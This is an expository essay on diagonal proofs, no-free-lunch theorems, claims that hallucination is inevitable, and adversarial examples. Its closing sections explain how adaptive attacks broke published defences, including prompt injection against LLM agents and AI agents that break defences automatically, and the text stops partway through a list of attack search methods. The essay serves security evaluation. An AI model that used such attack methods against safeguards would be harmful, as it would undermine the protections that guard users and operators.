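*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves a similar result that doesn't depend on any assumption about minds. It concerns programs that guess the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. A *predictor* is a program that takes any finite string of bits, always finishes, and outputs a guess, with no limit on the time or memory it uses. A sequence is *computable* if some program can write it out, bit by bit, for ever.

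For every predictor p, there is a computable sequence on which p is always wrong. We run p on the empty string and make the first bit the opposite of its guess. Then we run p on that bit and make the second bit the opposite of its new guess, and so on:

x₁ = 1 − p(empty string), and xₙ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁x₂…xₙ)

Each step finishes because p always finishes, so the sequence is computable. Each bit differs from p's guess, so p is never right.

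The sequence is also hardly more complex than p. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of a sequence or predictor is the length, in bits, of the shortest program for it. To generate the sequence, we need only the shortest program for p and a few fixed instructions that run it and flip the result. If those instructions take c bits, then

K(sequence) ≤ K(p) + c

where c is the same for every predictor.

Take the predictor "repeat the last bit, starting with 0".

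| Step | Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 1010…, which is about as simple as a sequence can be. A predictor that starts with 1 and then always flips the last bit gets every bit right. But the same construction, applied to this second predictor, produces 0000…, which the first predictor gets entirely right.

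| Predictor | Score on 1010… | Score on 0000… |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last bit, starting with 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Flip the last bit, starting with 1 | 100% | 0% |

Every predictor, however sophisticated, scores zero on the sequence built to contradict it, so that failure is unavoidable. But if that sequence is 1010…, the predictor does lack a simple ability, and we can tell because another predictor learns the sequence easily.

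Predictors that guess at random are also vulnerable, though they do less badly. Legg notes that a program can estimate the probability of each guess and always choose the bit the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor then does not do significantly better than tossing a coin.

Putnam, who had also criticized Lucas, used a diagonal construction against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in *"Degree of Confirmation" and Inductive Logic* (1963). Carnap wanted a formal rule for how strongly a set of observations supports a prediction. Putnam showed that for any such rule a computer can follow, there is a computable pattern of observations that the rule never predicts, however many observations it is given. Whenever the rule makes one outcome more likely than not, the pattern continues with the other. Like Lucas's argument, this construction starts from a rule already specified and produces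 a case where it fails.

### When one sequence defeats many predictors

Every predictor gets some computable sequence wrong, but no single computable sequence defeats every predictor. If a program can write out a sequence, another program can run it to find the next bit and give that bit as its guess. This predictor is always right about that sequence, and it is only slightly longer than the program it runs.

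A tester can build a single sequence that works against every predictor on a finite list, though it guarantees fewer errors from each. The tester contradicts the first predictor at step 1, the second at step 2, and so on, returning to the first after reaching the end of the list. With k predictors, each one errs at least once every k steps, so it errs infinitely often if the sequence continues forever.

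For the two predictors in the table, this gives 11001100…, on which "repeat" is wrong at every odd step and "flip" at every even step, so each scores 50%. No other single sequence could lower both scores, because the two predictors always disagree. Exactly one of them is right at each step, so their scores on any sequence average 50%. A tester could reduce both scores to zero only by choosing a separate sequence for each predictor.

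A predictor *learns* a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it. Legg's Theorem 4.3 states that any predictor that learns every sequence of complexity n or less must itself have a complexity of at least about n. Suppose a predictor p learns all of these sequences. It doesn't learn the sequence built to contradict it, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. But the sequence is at most c bits more complex than p, so p's complexity, K(p), must be greater than n − c. Ignoring the constant c, a predictor with a 1,000-bit program can't learn every sequence that a 2,000-bit program can generate. The theorem still allows each predictor to fail on a different sequence.

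Legg proves in Theorem 6.1 that for every n, there is a single computable sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. The sequence has a complexity of about n, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of n. At each step, his construction finds the predictor with the fewest errors so far and makes the next bit the opposite of its guess. Suppose that one predictor stopped making errors after its tenth. Every later step would then add an error to a predictor that had at most ten. With finitely many predictors, this can't continue forever, so every predictor must keep making errors. Contradicting the predictors in turn would also make them all err infinitely often.

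No program can tell in general which short programs always finish and so count as predictors. Legg's construction therefore includes the number of genuine predictors shorter than n bits, which takes only about n bits to write down. It runs all the short programs in parallel until that many have finished on every string tried so far. The selected set may include some wrong programs at first, but eventually it contains exactly the right ones.

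"No short predictor learns it" is a weaker result than it may sound. If the scoreboard has N predictors, the construction guarantees that each errs on roughly one step in N over the long run. There can be about a million programs shorter than 20 bits, so the guaranteed error rate could be as low as one in a million, and a predictor that is right nearly all the time could still count as having failed to learn.

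Such a sequence would also be almost impossible to use as a test. Legg proved that one small predictor, given enough time, learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute once n is large enough. A sequence that defeats all short predictors, including this one, exists, but it must take at least that many steps for infinitely many bits. For the hundredth bit, 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps per second. By contrast, a tester can contradict one known predictor just by running it and flipping each guess.

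### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

A *hallucination* usually means a plausible but false statement from a language model. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses diagonal constructions to argue that no amount of training can eliminate hallucinations. The paper treats a model as a program that returns an answer to every possible string of text. Training moves the model through a series of states, one for each number of examples it has been trained on. The truth is a function f that gives the one correct answer to each string. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, in every state, it answers at least one string incorrectly.

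Their three main theorems put the truth and the models in different orders:

- **Theorem 1:** For any list of models that a program can generate, there is one computable truth on which every model on the list hallucinates.
- **Theorem 2:** For any such list, there is one computable truth on which every model, in every state, errs on infinitely many strings.
- **Theorem 3:** For every computable model, there is a computable truth on which it errs on infinitely many strings. This truth may be different for each model.

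For Theorem 1, Xu and colleagues put all the states of all the models into one list, h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible strings into another, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the truth as

f(sᵢ) = some string other than hᵢ(sᵢ)

such as the next string in a fixed order. If s₀ is "What is the capital of France?" and h₀ answers "Paris", then f might make "Parit" the only correct answer. State h₁ gets s₁ wrong in the same way, and so on down the diagonal. Further training doesn't help, because each later state is also on the list and meets a contradiction of its own.

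For Theorem 2, the truth must contradict more models at once, so f(sᵢ) is a string that differs from the answers of h₀ through hᵢ. State h₂₀ therefore gets s₂₀ and every later string wrong. Such a string always exists because there are infinitely many possible answers. If the only answers were "yes" and "no", no answer could contradict two models that disagreed. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, tried to prove the same result in a way that would also work for two answers, by contradicting one model at each string. But they choose the model at string k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k, so each model is chosen only once. Contradicting the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would repair the proof, because each model would then be contradicted infinitely often.

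Theorem 3 follows from applying the earlier theorems to a list that contains a single model. The truth that a model gets wrong has to depend on the model, because no single computable truth makes every model err. A computable truth is itself a program that answers every string, so it counts as a model in this setting, and it makes no errors. For the same reason, no computable sequence defeats every predictor.

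The truth can be fixed before the model is chosen if the truth needn't be computable. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that there is one truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. Their construction resembles the one in Theorem 2, but it uses a list of all computable models, which exists mathematically although no program can generate it.

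Mohsin and colleagues give a more natural example, the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Any model must make infinitely many errors on this problem. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a finite table and so have a program that solves the halting problem, but Turing proved that no such program can exist.

| Result | Order | Truth |
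|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Theorems 1 and 2 | One truth for every model on a list | Computable, built from the models' answers |
| Xu and colleagues, Theorem 3 | A truth for each model | Computable, built from that model's answers |
| Suzuki and colleagues | One truth for every computable model | Not computable, built from the models' answers |
| Mohsin and colleagues, halting problem | One truth for every computable model | Not computable, independent of the models |

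Xu and colleagues conclude that real models must hallucinate too, because their formal world is part of the real one. This is true in the limited sense that no model can answer every possible question, including those that no program can solve. But it doesn't follow that a model must make mistakes about France or train fares. In the diagonal proofs, "Paris" is wrong only because a model gave it as an answer, whereas a railway's fares don't depend on what a model says about them.

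Their stronger examples are tasks whose correct answers don't depend on the model. One is to list every string of n characters from an alphabet of two. There are 2ⁿ such strings, or about a billion when n is 30. Every model whose computing time grows only as a fixed power of the question's length fails this same task once n is large enough, because it doesn't have time to write out all the strings.

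Xu and colleagues also accept some exceptions. A model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates in their sense, though it isn't much use. Theorem 3 also doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the truth from outside its training examples, for instance from a database. This is a large exception, because a railway could reasonably give its chatbot access to the fares.

### Infinitely many errors, but rare ones

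Even when a model errs on infinitely many strings, users may rarely see an error. Suppose that users ask s₀ half the time, s₁ a quarter of the time, s₂ an eighth of the time, and so on. In the construction for Theorem 2, the truth contradicts state h₂₀ on every string from s₂₀ onwards. Those infinitely many strings together make up only about one in a million of the questions users ask.

Suzuki and colleagues use this difference between the number and the probability of errors to answer Xu and colleagues. They prove that a suitable learning method can make the probability of a hallucination as small as anyone likes, whatever the truth is and whichever questions people tend to ask. The truth needn't even be computable. Their result depends on several assumptions:

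- The questions in the training data come independently from the same distribution as the questions that users will ask.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable, and every question has at least one acceptable answer.
- There is enough training data.
- To know *in advance* how much data is enough, the developer also needs some information about how long the questions tend to be.

The method in the proof is simple memorization. The program stores every question in the training data with its answer. If a user asks one of those questions, it returns the stored answer; otherwise it returns nothing. With enough data, it will have stored nearly every question users are likely to ask.

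The amount of data needed is enormous because it grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of exactly 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem showing that, without assumptions about language, no method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. They argue that if hallucinations are common in practice, the cause must be the data or the learning method, and the diagonal proof doesn't explain them. They don't recommend memorization or suggest that real models need exponentially large amounts of data.

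That seems right, since the diagonal proof would be just as true of a model that made one mistake in a billion years. But the reply doesn't show that hallucinations are negligible in any existing model, because no developer has the data that its proof requires. The proof also assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training data, which excludes an adaptive tester who has studied the model and can choose questions from outside that distribution. The memorizing program returns nothing for any long question that isn't in its training data, so the tester can make it fail every time, even if ordinary users almost never see it fail.

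## What the no-free-lunch theorems do and do not show

A diagonal construction defeats a program that someone has already written. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved similar results, the *no-free-lunch theorems*, about learning methods, which are procedures that turn training examples into a rule for answering new questions. Wolpert took the theorems to mean that all learning methods are equivalent on average. If that were true in the everyday sense, a failure on a test could hardly show that one method is weaker than another.

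### Breakfast in every possible world

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the result with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, a person predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on the previous days. The three mornings can turn out in 2³ = 8 ways. A prediction rule needs a guess for each of seven possible pasts (nothing yet, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN), so there are 2⁷ = 128 rules. The table gives the number of wrong guesses for two of these rules.

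| History | Always guess T | Repeat yesterday, starting with T |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 |

The two rules do well in different histories, but each has an error rate of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one. The same is true of the other 126 rules. Each morning, the past determines a rule's guess, and breakfast either matches it or doesn't. For any given rule, each history therefore produces a different pattern of right and wrong guesses, and each of the eight possible patterns occurs exactly once. Every rule's error rate averages 1/2 across the histories, the same as for tossing a coin.

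The diagonal sequence for "repeat yesterday", the history in which that rule is always wrong, begins NTN. But every rule also has a history in which it is always right, and the average gives both histories the same weight.

The theorem also covers learning from examples. Suppose a bowl can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A learner has tasted six kinds and must guess the answers for the other two. There are four possible pairs of answers. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in one case. Averaged over all four cases, any guess gets one of the two right, so tasting the other six doesn't help.

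### An average that rules out learning

These averages give every possible world the same weight. After two tasty breakfasts, the histories still possible are TTT and TTN. They have equal weight, so the chance of a tasty third breakfast is 50%. It would still be 50% after a thousand tasty breakfasts in a row. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore agree with earlier critics that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. All methods do equally well under this assumption because the past gives no information about the future.

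The philosopher Gerhard Schurz made a related point about infinite sequences. If every finite history of the same length has the same probability, then with probability 1 no program can write out the full sequence. Someone who assigns probabilities this way is certain in advance that the world has no pattern a computer could follow.

Wolpert replied that other weightings are possible, but that as many of them favour method A over method B as the reverse. He concluded that anyone who claims a formal justification for their favourite method has the burden of proof. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this argument gives every weighting equal weight, which repeats the original assumption one level up. They think Wolpert has the burden of justifying that assumption. This seems right, because a person can decline to assign probabilities to worlds at all, and then there is no basis for claiming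 that the methods are equivalent. Wolpert wrote that he wasn't claiming that all methods do equally well in practice.

An average over every possible answer key has little to do with testing. Ten yes-or-no questions about a railway's fares have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answer keys. A chatbot marked against all of them averages five out of ten, whether it knows the fares perfectly or answers at random. But the railway has only one list of fares, and a tester who marks against that list can easily tell a chatbot that knows the fares from one that guesses.

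### A world chosen after the learner

A different version of the theorem, from Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), needs no weighting. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives its proof in a form that a computer can check. Let X be the set of possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no label, and let m be the number of training examples. A distribution D supplies labelled inputs, both for training and afterwards. L(h) is the probability that a rule h mislabels a new input from D.

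For every learning method A, and every m smaller than half the size of X, there are a distribution D and a rule f such that:

- L(f) = 0, so f is perfect.
- With probability at least 1/7, A learns a rule h with L(h) > 1/8.

In other words, for every learner there is a task that some rule solves perfectly, but on which the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate above 12.5%. The condition on m is easy to meet when the inputs are text, because possible questions vastly outnumber training examples.

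The proof has four steps:

1. Choose 2m inputs and consider every possible way of labelling them. The m training examples reveal the labels of at most half of these inputs.
2. Take any input the learner hasn't seen, and pair up the labellings that differ only on that input. The learner sees the same training data under both, so it makes the same guess, which is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. Its average error on unseen inputs is therefore 1/2.
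3. At least half of the inputs are unseen, so the average error on all of them is at least 1/4. At least one labelling must be as bad as this average. Choose that one.
4. If the error exceeded 1/8 with a probability of less than 1/7, the average error would be below 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4, which contradicts step 3.

The proof averages over all labellings with equal weight, but only to show that a bad labelling exists. It does not assume that all labellings are equally likely.

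As in the diagonal proofs, the learner is chosen first and then the world. In the world that defeats A, one successful rival ignores its training data and always answers with f. That rival is right in this world but fails badly in many others.

If the test class contains every possible labelling, then every learner has an average error of at least 1/4 on some labelling. Its regret there is also at least 1/4, because a learner that ignores the data and always predicts that labelling has zero error. But that learner, like every other, has an average error of at least 1/4 on some other labelling, so no learner can avoid a worst-case error this large.

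### More failures than successes

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves that every method of prediction fails on far more sequences of bits than it succeeds on. As in Legg's theorems, a method succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making errors. From then on, the sequence is exactly what the method would predict from the bits so far, so each success corresponds to a finite string of opening bits. All the finite strings can be listed, but Cantor proved that the infinite sequences cannot. In mathematical terms, every method succeeds on *countably* many sequences and fails on *uncountably* many.

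A more lenient standard lets a method keep making errors, as long as their share of all its predictions shrinks towards zero. Every method then succeeds on uncountably many sequences and fails on uncountably many others, so Belot uses a different comparison, which is equivalent to a game. Two players take turns adding a finite string of bits to a growing sequence. One wants the method to succeed on the result, and the other wants it to fail. The second player can always win by adding bits that contradict the method's predictions until at least half of all its predictions have been wrong. Even if the first player then adds a billion bits that the method predicts correctly, the second can bring the share of errors back to at least half by adding a billion that it predicts wrongly.

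These results contradict the idea that all methods are equivalent. For any method, Belot constructs another that succeeds on all the same sequences and on some new ones. The new method is strictly better, so no method is best. Each method also has an "evil twin" that always makes the opposite guess and never succeeds on a sequence where the original does.

It isn't clear how much the comparison between the numbers of successes and failures matters for testing. Nearly all the failures are on sequences that no program can write out. If both the method and the sequence must be computable, successes and failures are both countable, and Belot needs a more technical definition of "common" to show that failures are still more common. The number of worlds in which a method fails also doesn't measure how likely we are to live in one of them.

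### Guarantees relative to a set of rules

The no-free-lunch theorems treat a learner as something that takes only data as input. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that many standard methods also require a *hypothesis class*, a set of rules from which the method may choose. The user picks this set based on what they know about the problem. One can then prove that a method does well relative to the set.

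The most common such method is *empirical risk minimization*, which picks the rule with the fewest errors on the training examples. Suppose the set H contains |H| rules, and the n training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as later questions. The learned rule's expected error is then higher than that of the best rule in H by at most

√( ln|H| / (2n) )

With a million rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most errors, gets equally close to the worst rule in H. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore reject the claim that the two methods are equally justified.

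*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) defines a set of rules H as *learnable* if there is a method that, for every distribution and with enough examples, will probably come close to the best rule in H. Because the same method must work for every distribution, the guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the distribution after seeing the method. This is possible because the method only has to come close to the best rule in H, which may itself do poorly on some distributions.

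The guarantee doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem. If H contains every labelling of 2m inputs and the learner has m examples, then ln|H| = 2m ln 2, and the formula gives a bound of √(ln 2), or about 0.83. That bound is useless, since guessing by coin toss has an error rate of only 0.5. To get a useful guarantee, the user must exclude most labellings in advance.

An obvious objection is that someone must justify the choice of H. David Hume argued that all learning from experience assumes that nature is uniform, and that no one can justify this assumption without relying on it. The philosopher Elliott Sober thought Hume had mixed up the order of quantifiers. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find this helpful because people can then debate a particular assumption on its merits, such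 as that refunds depend on the length of the delay. They accept that this assumption will rest on others, and that those may rest on others without end.

The reply is weaker for large neural networks, the kind of program behind modern chatbots. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that people disagree about whether such a network's learning method can be separated from its set of rules. Sterkenburg adds that the standard theory seems unable to explain why these networks do so well on new data. The formula is therefore a better guide to making a fair comparison than to predicting how a particular chatbot will perform.

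Testers face the same problem as learners. If the test class includes railways with every possible refund policy, a tester can mark any answer wrong by imagining a railway with the opposite policy. Every chatbot would fail such a test, just as it would fail one built by a diagonal construction.

Now suppose that the tester marks against the railway's published refund policy. They study the chatbot's answers, notice that it applies the ordinary rules to sleeper trains, which have their own rules, and ask ten questions about sleeper trains. The policy determines the correct answers, whichever questions the tester picks. This failure does count, because the company had a reason to include sleeper trains, and to mark by its own policy, before anyone looked at the chatbot. When a tester chooses the world after the learner, a failure counts only if that world belongs to a test class with this kind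 of justification.

### Small changes to a picture

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong, such as a photograph of a cat with small changes to its pixels. The test seems fair, since the picture still shows a cat whatever the model answers, but some theorems show that for certain kinds of data, every classifier has this weakness. They are stronger than the textbook no-free-lunch theorem because they fix the data first and show that every classifier fails on it, though not necessarily on the same pictures.

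In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues treat a picture made of n numbers as a point in n-dimensional space. Each class, such as cats, is a cloud of points. They make two assumptions:

- The cloud is spread out, so that its density has an upper limit.
- The classifier gives the label "cat" to no more than half of the space. At most one class can break this assumption, because two classes can't both fill more than half.

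The simplest case is a sphere of radius 1. Suppose a hemisphere is widened to include every point within a distance of 0.1. In three dimensions, the widened hemisphere covers about 55% of the surface. In 1,000 dimensions, it covers at least 99.6%. No other region that covers half the sphere grows less than a hemisphere when widened, a result called the *isoperimetric inequality*. So if the region that the classifier labels "not a cat" covers half the sphere, then at least 99.6% of the sphere is in that region or within 0.1 of it, whatever the region's shape. If cats are nowhere more than ten times as dense as an even spread, at most 4.2% of them can be labelled correctly and keep that label under every change of up to 0.1.

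The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it applies to every classifier, even a perfect one. That is a reason to question what the proof counts as a failure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several definitions of an adversarial example. The sphere proof counts any nearby picture that gets a different label from the original, whatever that picture now shows. If the true classes are this close together, a small change might turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and a perfect classifier should then change its label.

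Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, makes a different assumption about the data and calls the result a "strong no free lunch theorem". Each class must satisfy a *transport inequality*, a technical condition that holds, for example, if the class forms a bell-shaped cloud. Let σ be the natural noise level in the class, and let e be the classifier's ordinary error rate on it. The threshold is

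σ √( 2 ln(1/e) )

If an attacker may make changes 2σ longer than the threshold, at most 14% of the pictures in the class are safe, and that share falls quickly as the allowed changes get longer. The threshold is 3.0σ for an error rate of 1% and 4.3σ for an error rate of 0.01%, so cutting the error rate a hundredfold raises the threshold by less than half. In a picture made of 3,072 numbers, an attacker can reach a total change of 3.0σ by changing each number by about 5% of σ. The theorem applies to every classifier that makes some errors on the class, but it sets no limit when the error rate e is zero, because the threshold is then infinite.

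### Why "inevitable" is the wrong question

Pixel values usually have a minimum and a maximum, which we can call 0 and 1, so real pictures fit inside a cube better than on a sphere. For the cube, Shafahi and colleagues' bound, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate it, is that a random picture from a class is either misclassified or vulnerable with probability at least

1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

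where U is the highest density of the class and ε is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers. If U is 1, its smallest possible value, and ε is 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. If the attacker may instead change every number by up to 0.1, the same formula applies with ε = 0.1, and the result is below zero, so the bound gives no information.

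This is why Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed". Every classification problem has a limit on robustness that no classifier can beat, but that limit depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how one measures a change to the input, so the question has no answer without these details.

They also discuss ways to escape the bounds. A classifier that may answer "I don't know" could leave most of the cube unlabelled, although an attacker could then alter pictures to get that answer. Or an altered picture might exist but be too hard to find with any realistic amount of searching.

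### A stable network that training doesn't find

By contrast, *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) describes tasks for which stable and accurate networks exist, but training produces networks that tiny changes to the input can fool.

In the simplest version, each input is a pair of numbers. The first number alone determines the correct label, which alternates between 0 and 1 in narrower and narrower bands as that number approaches zero. The second number is zero for training examples labelled 0 and a tiny positive amount for those labelled 1, so a small network can label every example correctly by checking whether the second number is above zero. But an attacker can change that tiny amount to zero, which makes the network's answer wrong without affecting the correct label.

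A stable network would have to follow the bands. A network of a given size can switch its answer only a limited number of times along a line, so with enough examples there are too many bands for it to follow. A larger network can follow them all. For tasks like this, and any fixed network size, Bastounis and colleagues prove that three things are very likely once there are enough examples:

- Some network of that size labels all the training and validation examples correctly.
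- Every network of that size gets some of those examples wrong after a change that can be as small as the attacker likes.
- A network of a different size labels all the examples correctly, along with every input within a very small distance of them.

This failure is avoidable if the comparison includes larger networks. Among networks of the original size, every rival has the same problem.

The number of examples the theorem requires grows with the size of the network, so it covers a developer who chooses the size first and then collects more and more data, but not one who counts the examples first and then chooses a large enough network. Even then, training might not find the stable solution, because the larger network could still rely on the second number. Bastounis and colleagues prove separately that for some training sets a suitable network exists, but no algorithm can compute it with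 probability greater than 1/2.

| Result | Order of choice | Could another rule do better in the same world? |
|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | Learner, then world | Yes, a perfect one |
| Dohmatob; Shafahi and colleagues | World, then any classifier | Not beyond the bound |
| Bastounis and colleagues | Task, then network size, then number of examples | Yes, a network of a different size |

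The tasks in this proof are artificial, and it isn't clear how many real tasks resemble them. The mechanism is still plausible, because Bastounis and colleagues cite experiments in which networks relied on features that predict the label well but are easy to disturb.

### Do real pictures fit the assumptions?

Whether a failure on real photographs is avoidable depends partly on whether the photographs satisfy the assumptions behind the bounds. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection by replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels. Classifiers with ordinary training were much easier to fool on the enlarged pictures. But doubling the width and height doubles both the length of the change needed to fool every possible classifier and the length of the picture, so the underlying problem is no harder, and the extra weakness must have come from the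 training.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The two have nearly the same number of dimensions (3,136 and 3,072) and ten classes each, yet classifiers were far more vulnerable on the photographs. They attribute this to the greater variety within each class of photographs, which spreads the class out and lowers U.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues considered enlarged digits too simple to settle the question. They shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes, which changed the number of pixels but kept the subject the same. As the resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space of possible pictures. The density limit U therefore grows exponentially, and the bound can become useless.

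A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. With an illustrative ε of 10, the bound for the cube is above zero only if U is less than about 10¹³⁸. A hypothetical class spread evenly over 99% of the range of each number would have a U of about 10⁶⁵⁷, far above that limit. A class of real photographs is presumably much more concentrated.

So real photographs don't seem to meet the assumptions of the cube theorem. Yet Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks became easier as the resolution increased, as the theorem predicts, both for ordinary networks and for those with extra protection. Since the theorem's main assumption failed, this suggests that the vulnerability has another cause. The researchers leave open whether that cause is how the data and the geometry interact or how the networks are designed.

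This makes it more plausible that the failures are avoidable, but doesn't prove it. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small enough part of the space, a result that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues discuss. This condition is not sufficient, because the classes must also be far enough apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robust recognition of real images is impossible.

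Human vision may be the best evidence that a better classifier is possible. People still recognize a cat after pixel changes too small for them to notice. The comparison somewhat favors people, because an attacker searching for a change that fools a network can examine its calculations in detail, and can't do the same with a person.

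## Why a claim of security needs an attacker who knows the defence

It may seem unfair to test a defence against an attacker who can examine its calculations, but a claim that a system is secure covers that attacker too, unless the threat model rules them out. The case for *adaptive attacks*, which someone designs or tunes with knowledge of the defence they are meant to beat, has four steps:

1. To call a defence secure is to say that it holds against every attacker the threat model allows.
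2. Real attackers choose their methods after the defence is in place, and many can study it first. A realistic threat model therefore includes attackers who know how the defence works.
3. If one of these attackers succeeds more often than the claim permits, the claim is false.
4. If older attacks fail, the claim may still be false, because the people who made those attacks were aiming at something else.

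In symbols, let A be the set of attacks that the threat model allows. Let S(a, D) be the attack success rate of attack a against defence D, meaning the share of attempts or target tasks on which the attack gets what it wants. The claim is that

S(a, D) ≤ ε for every a in A

where ε is the highest rate the system's owner can accept. One attack in A with a higher rate refutes the claim. A tester who runs a fixed list of attacks learns only the highest rate on that list, and the highest rate in A may be much larger.

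Step 2 is an old assumption in cryptography. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Designs leak, and replacing one is slow and expensive. A key or password makes a better secret because its owner can change it quickly.

Old attacks are still useful under Step 4, because a defence that fails against them is certainly broken. But passing is weak evidence of security if the developers had those attacks in mind. RPO's developers, for example, tuned a protective prompt partly on existing attacks, so it would probably do well against similar ones whether or not it could stop new ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

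### Broken defences for image classifiers

Work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, first showed researchers why a defence should be tested by an attacker who knows how it works. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting altered pictures. The next year, with Anish Athalye, they broke a further group of defences, many of which had only made such pictures harder to find. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the *gradient*, which describes how the model's error changes as each pixel changes. A defence can make the gradient useless to these attacks, so the classifier looks secure even though the same altered pictures would still fool it.

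Developers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether this had solved the problem, they chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, with each defence illustrating a different idea, and published the results for all thirteen.

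Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen defences. Most added no robustness, with accuracy under attack falling to that of a baseline model. The new attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. The team contacted the developers of each defence. All but one group replied, and everyone who replied accepted that the attack worked.

A common mistake was to take an attack that had beaten an earlier defence and run it unchanged against a new one. Because the attack was adapted to the earlier defence, it is only a fixed test of the new one. The claim "we tested against adaptive attacks" is therefore a weaker assurance than it sounds.

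No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. That may no longer be true. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), one AI agent working alone broke 13% of real published defences, and an agent with a stronger model broke 21%. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the share is probably much higher now.

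### When the defender moves last

In all these cases the classifier stays the same while the attacker works. A classifier could instead update itself on each batch of pictures it receives, including the attacker's, before it labels them. The defender then seems to have the advantage of moving second.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined three defences of this kind. One of them, DENT, had appeared to raise accuracy under attack by more than 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. That figure came from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for models that don't change. The gain fell to less than 3 points under attacks that took DENT's updating into account.

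Updating the model after the attack gave the defender little advantage, because the update rule was fixed beforehand. An attacker who knows the rule can predict roughly which model will result. Updating after the attack helps only if the update depends on something the attacker can't predict, which Chen and colleagues call *private randomness* and compare to a secret key. They found that retraining the classifier on each new batch, with fresh random choices, made it significantly more robust against every attack they tried. This is weaker evidence than their refutation of DENT, because someone else may find a better attack.

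They also note that earlier tests used pictures in their natural order, which favours the defender. An attacker may be able to collect many pictures first and choose their order. When they attacked DENT this way, they broke it completely.

### Twelve defences for language models

Defences for language models mostly address jailbreaks or *prompt injection*, in which someone other than the user hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Prompt injection is especially dangerous for *agents*, which are models that can use software tools to do things such as send messages or delete files. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks broke all eight defences it studied.

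Nasr and colleagues ran a larger test. They examined twelve defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and used four kinds of search:

- **Gradient-based search**, as with image classifiers.
- **Reinforcement learning**, in which an attacking model improves through trial and error.
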